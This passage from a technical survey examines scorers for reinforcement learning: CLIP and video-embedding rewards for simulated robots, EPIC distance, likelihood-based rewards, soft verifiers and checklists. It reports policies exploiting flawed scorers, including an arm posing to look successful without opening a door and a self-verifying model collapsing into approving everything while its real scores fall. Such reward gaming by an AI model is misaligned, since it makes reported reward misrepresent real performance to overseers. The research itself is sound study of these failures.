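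Designers can describe the goal in a short sentence instead of defining it in terms of joint angles and points of contact. But the sentence leaves out most of what they want, so the reward depends heavily on which images CLIP has learned to associate with the words. In most set-ups the agent also receives the reward at every step, so it gains by staying in any state where the reward is high.

### Eight postures for a simulated humanoid

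Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues tested this reward on a humanoid figure in the physics simulator MuJoCo (*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). They wrote one sentence for each of eight postures, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and gave the policy no other reward. They trained it for 10 million steps, in 100-step episodes, with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored experience to predict future reward.

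Five postures had a success rate of 100%: kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising both arms and doing the splits. The rate was 64% for standing with hands on hips and stayed at 0% for both standing on one leg and crossing the arms.

One of the researchers rated the results by watching 100 episodes for each posture and recording roughly how many steps the figure spent in the correct position, following written criteria. Kneeling, for example, required both knees on the floor without a loss of balance. An episode was a success if the figure met the criteria for at least half of the steps, so a success rate of 100% doesn't mean the figure held the posture throughout. Rocamonde and colleagues call their protocol "very basic" and possibly biased, and they published videos so others could judge.

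They trained each posture with four random seeds and saved a copy of the policy every 128,000 steps. Of all these copies, they rated only the one with the highest CLIP reward. This selection requires no true reward, so it would also work in practice. However, the success rates describe whichever of the four runs had the highest CLIP reward and don't show how often a single run would succeed.

Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that the figure may be unable to balance on one leg because it has round feet. They blame CLIP for the other two failures, crossed arms and hands on hips, because both poses look much like standing. Rewording the sentences and adjusting the training settings brought no major improvement.

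### Discounting what the goal does not mention

An image also shows the floor, the lighting and the figure's build, all of which affect the cosine. Goal-baseline regularisation, which Rocamonde and colleagues introduced, reduces this influence with a second sentence that describes the scene in a neutral state, such as "a humanoid robot". Let g, b and s be the embeddings of the goal, the neutral description and the image, each scaled to length 1. Let p be the projection of s onto the line through b and g, that is, the point on the line closest to s. The reward is

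R = 1 − ½ ‖αp + (1 − α)s − g‖²

where α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 0, this equals the plain cosine. To see the effect of a higher α, let d be the distance from p to g and h the distance from s to the line. The two distances are at right angles, so the formula becomes

R = 1 − ½ [d² + (1 − α)²h²]

A higher α therefore shrinks the penalty for everything that doesn't distinguish the goal from the neutral scene. Suppose an image of a kneeling figure has d = 0.3 and h = 1.2, while an image of a standing figure has d = 0.5 and h = 1.1. Their plain cosines with the kneeling sentence are about 0.24 and 0.27, so the standing image gets the higher reward. At α = 0.5, h² has a quarter of its former weight, and the kneeling image gets the higher reward, 0.78 compared with 0.72.

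The reward in this formula peaks when p reaches g and falls once p exceeds g, so it doesn't favour exaggeration, unlike the baseline correction that Pappone and colleagues used for exam explanations.

The benefit was limited. For kneeling, intermediate values of α brought the scores closer to human labels, especially with small CLIP models. But the success rates for the eight postures all come from runs with α = 0. On the three postures that failed, α = 0.2 made little difference and higher values made the results worse. Changing the weights of the parts of CLIP's image embedding can't recover crossed arms if the embedding barely represents them.

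### Scorer size and realistic images

One of the two conditions for success that Rocamonde and colleagues found was the size of the scorer. They trained the kneeling policy with each of four CLIP models. It succeeded 100% of the time with the largest model then publicly available and 0% of the time with the other three. They conclude that the successful postures require the largest model, but they compared the models only on kneeling, with two seeds per model.

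The method also needed realistic images. CLIP was trained on captioned pictures from the internet, which look nothing like a simulator's default graphics. In the mountain car task, a standard test in which a car must reach the top of a hill, the default image is a simple line drawing. With this image, the CLIP reward was highest near the goal but rose and fell erratically along the way, and no policy learned the task. After the researchers added realistic textures to the car and the mountain, policies succeeded every time with most values of α.

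Changes to the scene also improved the humanoid's results. It knelt successfully in 36% of episodes in the original scene. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and adding a fixed camera with a better view raised it to 100%. Someone therefore had to prepare the scene for the scorer, even though the method needs no hand-written reward.

### Estimating a reward's quality before training

Training a policy is an expensive way to find out that a scorer is poor. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a way to compare two reward functions directly. Their EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) first removes any potential-based shaping from both rewards. It then uses their Pearson correlation ρ over a sample of steps:

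distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for perfectly negatively correlated ones. Adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the distance.

If a reward depends only on the state that an action leads to, removing the shaping just subtracts the average reward, which leaves the correlation unchanged. Rocamonde and colleagues could therefore label images 1 if they showed the goal and 0 if they didn't, and correlate the labels with the CLIP scores. With such labels, the correlation is

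ρ = (σ_label / σ_score) × (mean score of goal images − mean score of other images)

where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose two images of kneeling score 0.27 and 0.25, and two others score 0.24 and 0.22. The means differ by 0.03, the standard deviations are 0.5 for the labels and 0.018 for the scores, so ρ is about 0.83 and the distance 0.29.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises the step that removes shaping, because that step can evaluate a learned reward on inputs unlike its training data. This matters less for a CLIP reward, which depends on one image at a time and so is never evaluated on an impossible transition between two states.

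A more serious problem is the choice of sample. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits the return a policy loses by training on the wrong reward. For a finite set of states and actions, the loss is at most

16K · ‖R‖₂ · distance / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward and γ is the discount factor. K is large if either reward's best policy often takes steps that the sample rarely contains. For a true reward between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ), so the limit is informative only if 16K · ‖R‖₂ · distance is below 1. A scorer with one serious error in a rarely sampled state can have a small distance but a huge K.

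Gleave and colleagues built such a reward for a task in which a point must move around a wall to a goal. The reward, called Mirage, matched the true reward except near a false goal on the far side of the wall, where it was higher. On steps from a random policy, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017, compared with 0.036 for a reward learned from labelled examples. But the policy trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.5 for the policy trained on the learned reward. When the sample also included steps from an expert policy, Mirage's distance rose to 0.397, because in some episodes the point now got past the wall and then strayed from the true goal.

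The kneeling experiment shows a milder form of this problem. EPIC distance improved smoothly with the size of the CLIP model, but success jumped from 0% to 100% between the two largest models. This may be because the distance reflects average scores, while training pushes the policy toward the highest ones. If a half-crouch scores slightly above a proper kneel, the policy will learn to crouch, even if the scorer separates kneeling from non-kneeling poses well on average.

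The labelled images also came from a policy trained with the largest CLIP model, so they may leave out wrong postures that a smaller model would have scored highly. This also shows why it is hard in practice to check a scorer before training, since the check requires images of the goal, which an untrained policy seldom produces.

### Whole videos and lists of goals

A single image can show whether a figure is kneeling, but not how it moves. In *RoboCLIP*, Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead embedded a video of the whole episode. They used S3D, a model trained on clips of people doing everyday tasks, to compare 32 frames of the episode with either a sentence or one demonstration video. The policy's only reward was the dot product of the two embeddings, given at the end of the episode.

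In simulated tasks such as closing a drawer, policies trained on a sentence earned more than twice the true reward of two established methods that learn from a demonstration. Those methods had access to the simulator's exact state, while the RoboCLIP reward used only pixels. On harder tasks, such as opening a tap, the robot sometimes approached the object without finishing the task. Further training on one robot demonstration roughly tripled performance.

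The demonstration videos also affected the policy's style of movement. In one video, the robot opened a hinged cabinet with a twirl of the wrist. The trained policy copied the twirl, missed the handle and opened the door by pushing near the hinge. The reward had captured how the robot moved at least as well as what the movement was for.

Sontakke and colleagues got worse results when they added more demonstrations. They averaged the demonstrations' embeddings, which gives the same reward as averaging the separate scores, since the dot product with an average is the average of the dot products. As with several written references, averaging can favour an attempt that vaguely resembles every demonstration.

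Sontakke and colleagues also tried CLIP on the last image of each episode and got no useful signal, which they attribute to the lack of information about motion. The results of Rocamonde and colleagues suggest that a small scorer or unrealistic graphics could have had the same effect. Another caution is that Sontakke and colleagues chose the copy of the policy with the highest true reward, which they acknowledge is impossible where no true reward exists.

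Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, kept to images but made the reward binary. Their scorer compares each image with the sentence for the current goal and with sentences for other goals in the same environment. It converts the cosines c into a probability:

p(goal) = exp(c_goal / τ) / Σₖ exp(cₖ / τ)

The sum covers all the sentences, and τ is a small number called the temperature. If p exceeds a threshold, the policy receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Otherwise, the reward is 0.

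This formula turns small differences between cosines into large differences in probability. If the goal scores 0.28 and two alternatives score 0.26 and 0.25, a temperature of 0.01 gives the goal a probability of 0.84. Raising all three cosines by 0.05 leaves this probability unchanged, because it depends only on the differences between them. But the comparison can only detect when an image matches another goal on the list. If no sentence on the list describes standing beside a mug without lifting it, an image of this can still get a high probability for "lift the mug".

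Baumli and colleagues used the reward in a simulated house, where the agent had to find, lift or move objects, and on an emulated Android phone, where it had to open apps. In both, the true reward rose with the CLIP reward but stayed lower. Increasing the scorer from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters improved both its accuracy on recorded episodes and the policies trained with it. This result supports the finding about scorer size in a different kind of task, where the improvement was more gradual.

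Goals worded as "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than those worded as "Open [app]". Baumli and colleagues suggest this is because captions in CLIP's training data usually describe what an image shows and seldom give commands. Because CLIP handles negation poorly, it is also safer for a goal to describe what should be visible than what should be absent.

### Misaligned rewards and a repair

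Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) obtained much worse results with the plain method in *FuRL*. They tested it on ten tasks from Meta-world, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm opens doors, presses buttons and moves objects. Policies trained with the method of Rocamonde and colleagues, with or without goal-baseline regularisation, solved none of the tasks.

Fu and colleagues call the rewards "fuzzy" because they capture the general meaning of a scene but get details wrong. In the door task, for example, the arm moved to where it would be after opening the door, without ever touching the handle. It stayed there and never completed the task during training. The arm's position made the image resemble success, even though the door was still closed.

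Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the contrast with the humanoid. A posture involves the whole body and fills much of the image, while opening a door depends on contact between a gripper and a small handle. Rocamonde and colleagues also adapted the colours and camera to suit CLIP.

Fu and colleagues then added the score to a true reward of 1 for completing the task, with a weight of 0.05. They used two scorers, CLIP and LIV, a model designed for robotics. The table gives the average success rate over the ten tasks and five runs:

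| Reward | Success |
|---|---|
| Embedding score only | 0% |
| True reward only | 37% |
| True reward and LIV score | 28% |
| True reward and CLIP score | 38% |
| True reward and LIV score, with a second policy | 54% |
| FuRL with CLIP | 70% |
| FuRL with LIV | 76% |

The unmodified CLIP score barely changed the average, and the unmodified LIV score lowered it. Even a small weight can cause harm if the policy collects the score at every step. Suppose the weight is 0.05 and a wrong position has a cosine 0.2 higher than the alternatives. Staying there for 100 steps earns an extra 100 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1 before discounting, as much as one reward for success. As with the bonus for the simulated bicycle, no later penalty cancels this reward.

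The FuRL method repairs the reward by adding a small trainable network after each of the frozen scorer's two encoders. A margin loss trains these networks to make images from successful attempts score higher than images from failed ones, and later images in a successful attempt score higher than earlier ones. Yao and colleagues used the same kind of loss to train their encoder on counsellors' replies.

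There is nothing to learn from until the first success, so FuRL also trains a second policy on the true reward alone. The two policies take turns within an episode, and the second can move the arm away from where the first got stuck. Before the first success, FuRL ranks images by how close their embeddings are to that of a picture of the goal. The picture helps, but FuRL still averaged 70% without it.

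Adding the second policy raised the result with LIV from 28% to 54%, and adjusting the scores accounted for most of the remaining improvement. When the goal's position changed between episodes, FuRL's advantage was smaller, at 64.6% compared with 49.8% for the true reward alone. No method solved the two tasks that required the arm to grasp an object and then place or insert it.

Both repairs depend on knowing when the agent has succeeded. FuRL can therefore speed up learning where a true reward is rare, but it can't correct the scores for a goal that no program can check. Fu and colleagues expect larger scoring models to be less fuzzy but doubt that size alone will remove the problem.

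### Rewards for pretraining only

Another way to limit the harm from a bad score is to stop using it before the policy learns the final task. Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023) take this approach with LAMP, the method they present in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*. They first plotted the scores of three pretrained models over the course of expert demonstrations. The curves were noisy and did not rise steadily as the robot approached its goal, so they judged the scores unsuitable as the main reward for a task.

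In LAMP, a robot arm instead practises with many objects and thousands of combinations of scenery and instructions, and the reward is

0.9 × novelty + 0.1 × language score

where novelty is high for situations whose outcome the agent can't yet predict. Afterwards, the policy trains on a hand-written reward for one task. The language score comes from R3M, a model trained on videos of people. R3M isn't a cosine scorer. It takes the first image, the current image and the instruction, and a trained network estimates how well the instruction explains the change between the images.

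On simulated tasks such as picking up a cup, policies pretrained with LAMP learned faster than policies without pretraining. They did as well as or better than policies pretrained on novelty alone, so the language score helped on some tasks.

The meaning of the instructions sometimes mattered little. Pretraining on snippets of Shakespeare worked about as well as pretraining on relevant commands when there was no novelty reward, but much worse when there was one. Adeniji and colleagues suggest that relevant instructions help to direct the agent's exploration towards useful objects. The results also imply that a score can help pretraining simply by making the agent try varied behaviour, even if the score carries little information about the task.

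### Alternatives to the cosine

*Discovering Temporal Structure*, a 2025 survey by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, treats embedding similarity as one of several uses of pretrained models in reinforcement learning. Other ways to get a reward from a model include asking it for feedback and having it write the reward as a computer program.

A generative vision-language model could answer a question about an image in words, such as whether the door is open. None of the robot and phone experiments described here compares such a model with an embedding reward during training. Rocamonde and colleagues mention earlier work that fine-tuned Flamingo, a generative model, to detect success, but that work did not use Flamingo's judgements to train policies by reinforcement learning.

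There is slightly more evidence on models trained to estimate progress. R3M partly fits this description, since its training made scores rise over the course of a video. For one task, picking up a cup, Adeniji and colleagues compared it with a reward built from CLIP:

reward = (current image − first image) · (instruction − opposite instruction)

Each term stands for an embedding, and the opposite of "close microwave" would be "open microwave". Subtracting the first image and the opposite instruction removes much of what stays the same throughout the task. R3M gave consistently good results, and the CLIP reward gave reasonable ones. Both were used only for pretraining, where errors do less harm, so the comparison doesn't show which would work better as the sole reward. FuRL also trained its adjusted scores to rise with progress, but the training relied on successes that a program had already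 identified.

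## Likelihoods, judges and checklists as graded rewards

Language models can also supply graded rewards without comparing embeddings. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so the probability it gives the reference answer can serve as the score. A prompted model can instead grade the answer, either as a whole or one requirement at a time. These rewards usually take more compute than a cosine similarity, and they miss different errors.

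### The probability of the reference answer

VeriFree, the method of Zhou and colleagues, scores the policy's reasoning by how probable it makes the reference answer. The policy first reasons about a question x. The program then puts the reference y* where the policy's own final answer would go, runs the policy once over the combined text and multiplies the probabilities of the reference's tokens:

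R = π(y* | x, z) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here z is the reasoning and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given everything before it. If the reference has a probability of 0.6 after one line of reasoning and 0.1 after another, the two lines of reasoning get rewards of 0.6 and 0.1.

The update reinforces reasoning with a higher R than the other attempts. It also trains the policy to write the reference answer after each line of reasoning, weighted by R, so the policy learns the answer mainly from reasoning that leads to it.

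Long references are a problem because a product of many probabilities is tiny and unstable. Suppose the teacher's sentence about the sky has 22 tokens. If each has a probability of 0.8, the product is about 0.007, and if each has 0.7, it is about 0.0004, so a modest difference in quality changes the reward nearly twentyfold. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions whose reference had fewer than seven tokens, and had about 61,000 left after further filtering.

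On these short answers, VeriFree did as well as using a trained verifier. It raised an eight-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% when a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model checked the answers. With a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, the two methods scored 46.9% and 47.0%. The verifier's reward also included penalties for format and length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the correctness signal came from.

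In RLPR, Yu and colleagues replaced the product with an average:

r = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

In their example, a reference has three tokens with probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. If the first rises to 0.05, the product of the probabilities grows fivefold, while their average only goes from 0.54 to 0.55. An unexpected synonym in the reference therefore lowers the average much less than the product. When they trained with the product on references of any length, accuracy was 33.5% on TheoremQA and 34.2% on Minerva, below the untrained model's 41.4% and 37.6%. Training with the average gave 55.4% and 56.5%.

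RLPR also subtracts a base score r₀, the average probability of the reference's tokens when the policy answers without reasoning:

reward = r − r₀, limited to the range from 0 to 1

The aim is to remove the influence of the question and the reference, since some references are easy to guess. But r₀ is the same for every attempt at a question, so an algorithm that subtracts the group's mean, as GRPO does, would cancel r₀ anyway. The lower limit does matter, because it gives a reward of 0 to any reasoning that makes the reference less likely than it is without reasoning. Removing the whole step lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on TheoremQA and 2.4 on Minerva.

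Yu and colleagues also compared how reliably different scorers ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People marked eight answers to each of 50 maths and 50 general questions. On the general questions, a rule-based checker reached 0.61 and a trained verifier 0.69. The average token probability did better than the verifier on both kinds of question, even when a model with half a billion parameters computed it. This suggests that a small frozen model could do the scoring, although in RLPR the policy scores itself.

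A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with RLPR averaged 53.6% over seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6% for rule-based rewards and 52.0% for a model trained with a verifier. With a Llama model, RLPR's lead over rule-based rewards was wider, at 42.3% to 38.5%.

Neither VeriFree nor RLPR scores the final answer that the policy wrote. VeriFree discards that answer, while RLPR reinforces it together with the reasoning but computes the score with the reference answer in its place. Under RLPR, a wrong answer after good reasoning therefore gets the same reward as a right one. This matters little if a short answer follows almost automatically from the reasoning, but an explanation of several sentences leaves more room for new mistakes.

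### Reasoning as a hidden variable

Tang and colleagues start from the probability of the reference a* averaged over all the reasoning c that the policy might write. They treat the reasoning as a hidden variable, something that influences the answer but does not appear in the data. A program can't compute this average exactly, so their method, JEPO, maximises a quantity that never exceeds its logarithm:

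log π(a* | x) = log E[π(a* | x, c)] ≥ E[log π(a* | x, c)]

Jensen's inequality implies that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. If the reference answer has probability 0.5 after one line of reasoning and 0.01 after another, the logarithm of the average is −1.37, while the average of the logarithms is −2.65. To narrow this gap, a second version of JEPO averages the reference answer's probability over n sampled lines of reasoning before taking the logarithm.

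JEPO compares each sample with the others in its group. In the simple version, the two lines of reasoning above have advantages of +3.91 and −3.91 before rescaling. In the version with several samples, they have +3.24 and −0.67. This version penalizes the poor attempt less because a poor attempt hardly matters when another attempt explains the answer.

JEPO also trains the policy to write the reference after its reasoning. Zhou and colleagues object that it does this at full weight even when the reasoning is wrong, which teaches the policy to ignore its own reasoning. In their example, the reasoning concludes that 7 apples remain when the right answer is 6. JEPO would still train the policy to write "6" after it, while VeriFree gives this reasoning a small weight. Tang and colleagues saw a related problem on short maths answers, where a large weight on writing the reference led to overfitting.

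However, the objection mainly applies to the simple version. In the other version, the gradient of the logarithm weights each line of reasoning by its share of the total probability, so the two above get 98% and 2%. Flawed reasoning gets a large weight only if the whole group is flawed.

Zhou and colleagues also write that methods of this kind consistently did worse than training with a checker. Tang and colleagues report more favourable results. On MATH, their version with several samples did worse than training with a checker on the training questions but matched it on the test questions, and with a 70-billion-parameter model it did slightly better.

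JEPO was more useful where the checker could handle only part of the data. In a set of about 22,000 maths problems, at least 40% had answers that the checker could not verify. JEPO improved more slowly than checker-based training when the checker alone graded the results, but scored slightly higher when a language model also reviewed the answers that the checker had rejected. Using the checker for groups with at least one accepted answer and JEPO for the rest combined the strengths of both methods.

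Tang and colleagues also trained a policy on long proofs, and it gave unseen reference proofs a higher probability than a policy trained with supervised fine-tuning did. They did not assess the proofs the policy wrote, so this doesn't show that it learned to prove more. Dividing the log-probability by the length of the proof made training fail, even though averaging was essential to RLPR. The logarithm may explain the difference, because it turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so one improbable token subtracts a fixed amount instead of shrinking the whole reward.

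### The reference given the produced answer

Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, score the answer that the policy actually produced. Their reward, CER, is the probability that the policy would give the reference a*, averaged over the lines of reasoning that could have led to the produced answer a. With M sampled lines of reasoning s₁ to s_M, the estimate is

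CER(a) = Σⱼ π(a | sⱼ) π(a* | sⱼ) / Σⱼ π(a | sⱼ)

Suppose the reference is 14. One line of reasoning gives 14 a probability of 0.8 and 13 a probability of 0.1, while another gives them 0.2 and 0.6. The reward for answering 14 is then (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2)/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.68, and the reward for answering 13 is (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2)/(0.1 + 0.6) ≈ 0.29.

In one example from training, the question was how many positive multiples of 7 below 1,000 end in the digit 3. The right answer, 14, earned 0.752, while the wrong answers 13 and 94 earned 0.313 and 0.00004. Xiao and colleagues explain the score for 13 by its closeness to 14, but the formula doesn't measure numerical distance. A more likely reason is that the same counting method gives 14, or 13 after a small mistake. The reward therefore credits a shared approach, which may be useful, but it also reinforces 13 when the other answers in its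 group are worse.

The formula also rewards paraphrases. For the question "Is quantum physics deterministic?", with the reference "No", the policy gave 16 answers in 10 different wordings, such as "Quantum physics is not deterministic." All 16 earned a positive reward, whereas an exact-match rule would accept only "No".

Xiao and colleagues compared CER with other rewards on 50,000 university-level questions outside maths. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks for two sizes of policy and the training time for the smaller one on four graphics processors:

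| Reward | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 46.5 | 49.5 | 45.2 |
| Rule-based checker | 47.6 | 51.7 | 54.7 |
| VeriFree | 44.9 | 48.4 | 58.7 |
| Trained verifier | 47.7 | 51.8 | 57.5 |
| CER, M = 4 | 48.0 | – | 55.6 |
| CER, M = 16 | 48.7 | 52.3 | 67.4 |
| Average of CER and rules | 49.0 | 52.5 | – |

CER scored higher than every other single reward, but it beat the trained verifier by at most a point. With training on maths instead, CER matched the rules. The hours are only a rough measure of how much computation scoring takes. A rule needs little computation, so the 9.5 hours it added over exact match may come partly from longer answers.

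VeriFree did worse than exact match here. It also scored lower than a trained verifier (49.4% against 52.0%) when Yu and colleagues reran it on another model, though it matched or beat a trained verifier in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues chose their questions by subject and difficulty rather than by the length of the reference answer, which may have put VeriFree at a disadvantage.

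CER probably loses its advantage on long answers. A specific 25-word sentence is very improbable except after the reasoning that produced it, so that reasoning gets nearly all the weight in the sum. The estimate then approaches π(a* | s) for that reasoning alone, which is VeriFree's reward.

### A verifier's confidence

A language model can instead read the answer and the reference together. The verifier of Su and colleagues receives the question, the last step of the policy's answer and the reference, and outputs 1 for a match or 0 for none. The binary reward is this verdict. The soft reward is the probability behind it:

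r = π(1) if the verdict is 1, and r = 1 − π(0) if the verdict is 0

Both are close to the probability the verifier assigns to 1, so a borderline answer earns around 0.5. The score measures the verifier's confidence that the answer matches the reference, so even a half-right answer will score near 0 or 1 if that confidence is very low or very high.

A large verifier is expensive to run for every sample, and a small one was worse when used as it came. On maths, rewards from a 72-billion-parameter model produced a policy with 62.7% accuracy, while a 7-billion-parameter model produced 58.8%. Su and colleagues therefore trained the small model on 160,000 verdicts of the large one. They collected the answers during an earlier reinforcement learning run, so the training data included the odd formats that a changing policy produces. The table gives the accuracy of policies trained with the resulting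 verifier:

| Algorithm | Maths, binary | Maths, soft | College subjects, binary | College subjects, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 62.5 | 62.2 | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| RLOO | 63.0 | 62.9 | 28.1 | 30.0 |
| REINFORCE++ | 62.0 | 61.3 | 29.1 | 29.0 |

Soft rewards made almost no difference on maths, where the verifier was probably so certain that its confidence was nearly binary. On college subjects, they helped with two of the three algorithms, but not with REINFORCE++. Su and colleagues attribute the gains to more cautious scores for ambiguous answers, but this doesn't explain why REINFORCE++ didn't benefit.

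The choice of verifier had a larger effect than the choice between binary and soft rewards. With binary rewards and 100,000 training examples, accuracy on college subjects was 35.0% with the trained verifier and 16.9% with the rule-based one. The rule-based verifier had given 26.2% with 20,000 examples. The 72-billion-parameter model used to train the verifier also marked the final tests, which may favour policies trained on its judgements, although its marks agreed closely with GPT-4o's.

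### Checklists and partial credit

None of these methods works without a reference answer. A checklist can, because a language model can derive the requirements from the prompt itself. In Soft-RLVR, the basic method of Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, a language model writes a list of K yes-or-no criteria for each prompt before training starts. During training, a verifier judges each answer against each criterion, and the reward is the share that it passes:

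R = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K

where vₖ is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 otherwise. Suppose a user requests a packing list of ten items that includes a torch and leaves out food. A list of ten items with a torch and a bar of chocolate meets two of the three criteria and earns 2/3. To steady each verdict, the verifier can judge the same criterion several times, and the criterion counts as met if enough of the verdicts are positive.

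Averaging reduces noise. If the verifier's errors on different criteria are independent, the variance of the reward is at most 1/(4K). But partial credit also rewards answers that fail. Dash and colleagues compare the resulting updates with those from a perfect pass-or-fail mark, and they prove that a checklist comes at least as close as a single overall verdict on a failing answer whenever

(1 − q′ + α′Δ)² + 1/(4K) ≤ 1 − q

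Here Δ is the share of criteria that the failing answer meets. The verifier correctly accepts a met criterion at rate p′ and correctly rejects an unmet one at rate q′, and α′ = p′ + q′ − 1. An overall verdict correctly rejects a failing answer at rate q.

Suppose a verifier judges each of five criteria correctly 90% of the time, so α′ is 0.8. For an answer that meets one criterion, the left side is (0.1 + 0.16)² + 0.05 ≈ 0.12, so the guarantee holds if overall verdicts wrongly approve at least 12% of such answers. For an answer that meets four, the left side is about 0.60, so overall verdicts would have to wrongly approve at least 60%. Checklists are therefore easiest to justify for answers that meet few of the criteria. Giving partial credit to near misses conflicts with a strict standard, unless partial success has real value.

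On IFEval, where a program can check the results, training on checklist rewards raised scores by up to 11.1 points, although the rewards came only from the learned verifier.

Dash and colleagues then let the policy act as its own verifier, which removes the need for a second model. The score on IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps, while the measured reward rose. They call this "always-yes collapse". Because the policy and the verifier share weights, an update can raise the reward by making the verifier more lenient instead of improving the answers. Once nearly every criterion passes, the rewards no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones.

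Their remedy, Soft-SVeRL, also trains the model on labelled verdicts, replays earlier examples and penalises a general rise in approvals. They report that self-verification needs such measures to work.

VeriFree, RLPR, JEPO and CER also use the policy as the scorer, but they are less prone to this kind of collapse. Their score depends on the probability the policy assigns to a fixed reference answer, so the policy can't raise it simply by giving its own outputs high scores. It can still learn to predict the reference regardless of its reasoning, which is the overfitting that Tang and colleagues observed.

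### Scoring the sky explanations

Suppose three students explain why the sky is blue. One paraphrases the teacher's sentence, saying that gas bounces short wavelengths around. Another gives a fluent but wrong answer that uses the word "absorb", and the third gives a correct answer that mentions the fourth power of the frequency. A likelihood method can score each explanation by putting it in place of the reasoning and measuring the probability that the policy then assigns to the teacher's sentence.

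The wrong answer could easily score higher than the paraphrase, because language models tend to repeat phrases from the preceding text and the wrong answer contains most of the teacher's words. Suppose that after reading it, the policy gives 17 of the teacher's 22 words a probability of 0.95, four words 0.3 and "scatter" only 0.02. The average is 0.79. If the paraphrase gives "scatter" 0.3 and every other word 0.5, its average is 0.49. The product is also higher for the wrong answer, by a factor of several hundred. A low enough probability for "scatter" would reverse the order of the products, but not of the averages, because one word in 22 can lower an average by at most 0.045. The answer about the fourth power shares few of the teacher's words, so it would have the same disadvantage as the paraphrase.

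CER avoids the copying in principle, because the policy predicts the reference from sampled reasoning without seeing the student's answer. Reasoning that leads to "absorb" should seldom lead to "scatter", so the wrong answer should score low. But with sentences this long, the estimate would depend on very small probabilities.

The soft verifier is the most likely to catch the error, since it reads both sentences and judges whether they match. It should accept the paraphrase. It might reject the answer about the fourth power, because its instructions require an exact match and count unclear cases as failures.

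A checklist catches the error only if a criterion covers it. The criterion "gives a physical cause" would pass all three answers. Suppose instead that a checklist gives equal weight to four criteria: the answer mentions the air, says that it scatters light, says that blue is affected more than red, and explains why the colour comes from every direction. The paraphrase meets all four, while the wrong answer meets three and scores 0.75. The answer about the fourth power might also score 0.75, because it doesn't mention direction. The checklist would then give a correct but incomplete answer the same score as one with the wrong mechanism.

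### Costs and dependence on the policy

| Scorer | Needs a reference | Work per answer | Effect of one wrong word | Changes with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding cosine | Usually | One pass of an encoder | Often slight | No |
| VeriFree, JEPO | Yes | One pass of the policy | Can be large, but copying may hide it | Yes |
| RLPR | Yes | One pass of the policy | Small for long references | Yes |
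| CER | Yes | Up to 17 passes with 16 attempts | Large if different reasoning leads to it | Yes |
| Soft verifier | Yes | One short verdict from a second model | Large if the verifier notices | No |
| Checklist, separate verifier | No | One or more verdicts per criterion | 1/K for each criterion it breaks | No |
| Checklist, self-verified | No | The same, without a second model | The same | Yes |

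Scoring existing text is much faster than generating new text because the model can process all the tokens at once. The likelihood methods therefore add little to the time spent sampling the reasoning. CER needs more scoring passes because it scores each distinct answer once against every line of reasoning.

A scorer that changes with the policy makes rewards from different stages of training hard to compare, since a reward of 0.5 may mean something different after a thousand steps. This does little harm within a group, because the same version of the policy scores every answer. The greater risk is that the scorer shares the policy's errors. A policy that wrongly associates the blue sky with absorption will give the teacher's sentence a low probability even after good reasoning. A frozen encoder or verifier also makes errors, but they don't change with the policy's.

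### Trials that include an embedding score

Few experiments compare these rewards directly with an embedding score. VeriFree, RLPR, JEPO, CER and the soft verifier were tested against rules, trained verifiers, supervised fine-tuning or one another, but not against an embedding reward. Their gains over exact match therefore don't show whether cosine similarity would have done as well with less computation.

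The closest evidence comes from the experiments on written explanations. Pappone and colleagues found that an embedding reward led to better-rated explanations than an LLM judge's scores did, while Li and colleagues got better results from PrefBERT, an encoder trained on quality ratings, than from BERTScore. Neither experiment included a likelihood reward or a checklist. RLPR would be the most informative likelihood method to test against cosine similarity, because it accepts references of any length and a single wrong word in a long answer can leave both scores almost unchanged.

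## When an imperfect score improves the policy

Every scorer described so far makes errors, yet many of the policies trained with them improved. Whether a policy improves depends on which answers the scorer gets wrong and how often the policy produces them. A short calculation makes this precise and explains how the same score can help early in training and do harm later.

### How quality changes as optimisation gets stronger

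Take a single prompt, and let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model writes answer y. Training with a KL penalty maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Let L = 1/β, so that a large L means a cheap penalty and strong optimisation. The best policy under this objective is

p_L(y) = p₀(y) exp(L · r(y)) / Z

where r(y) is the score and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reason is that for any policy π,

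E[r] − (1/L) KL(π, p₀) = (1/L) [log Z − KL(π, p_L)]

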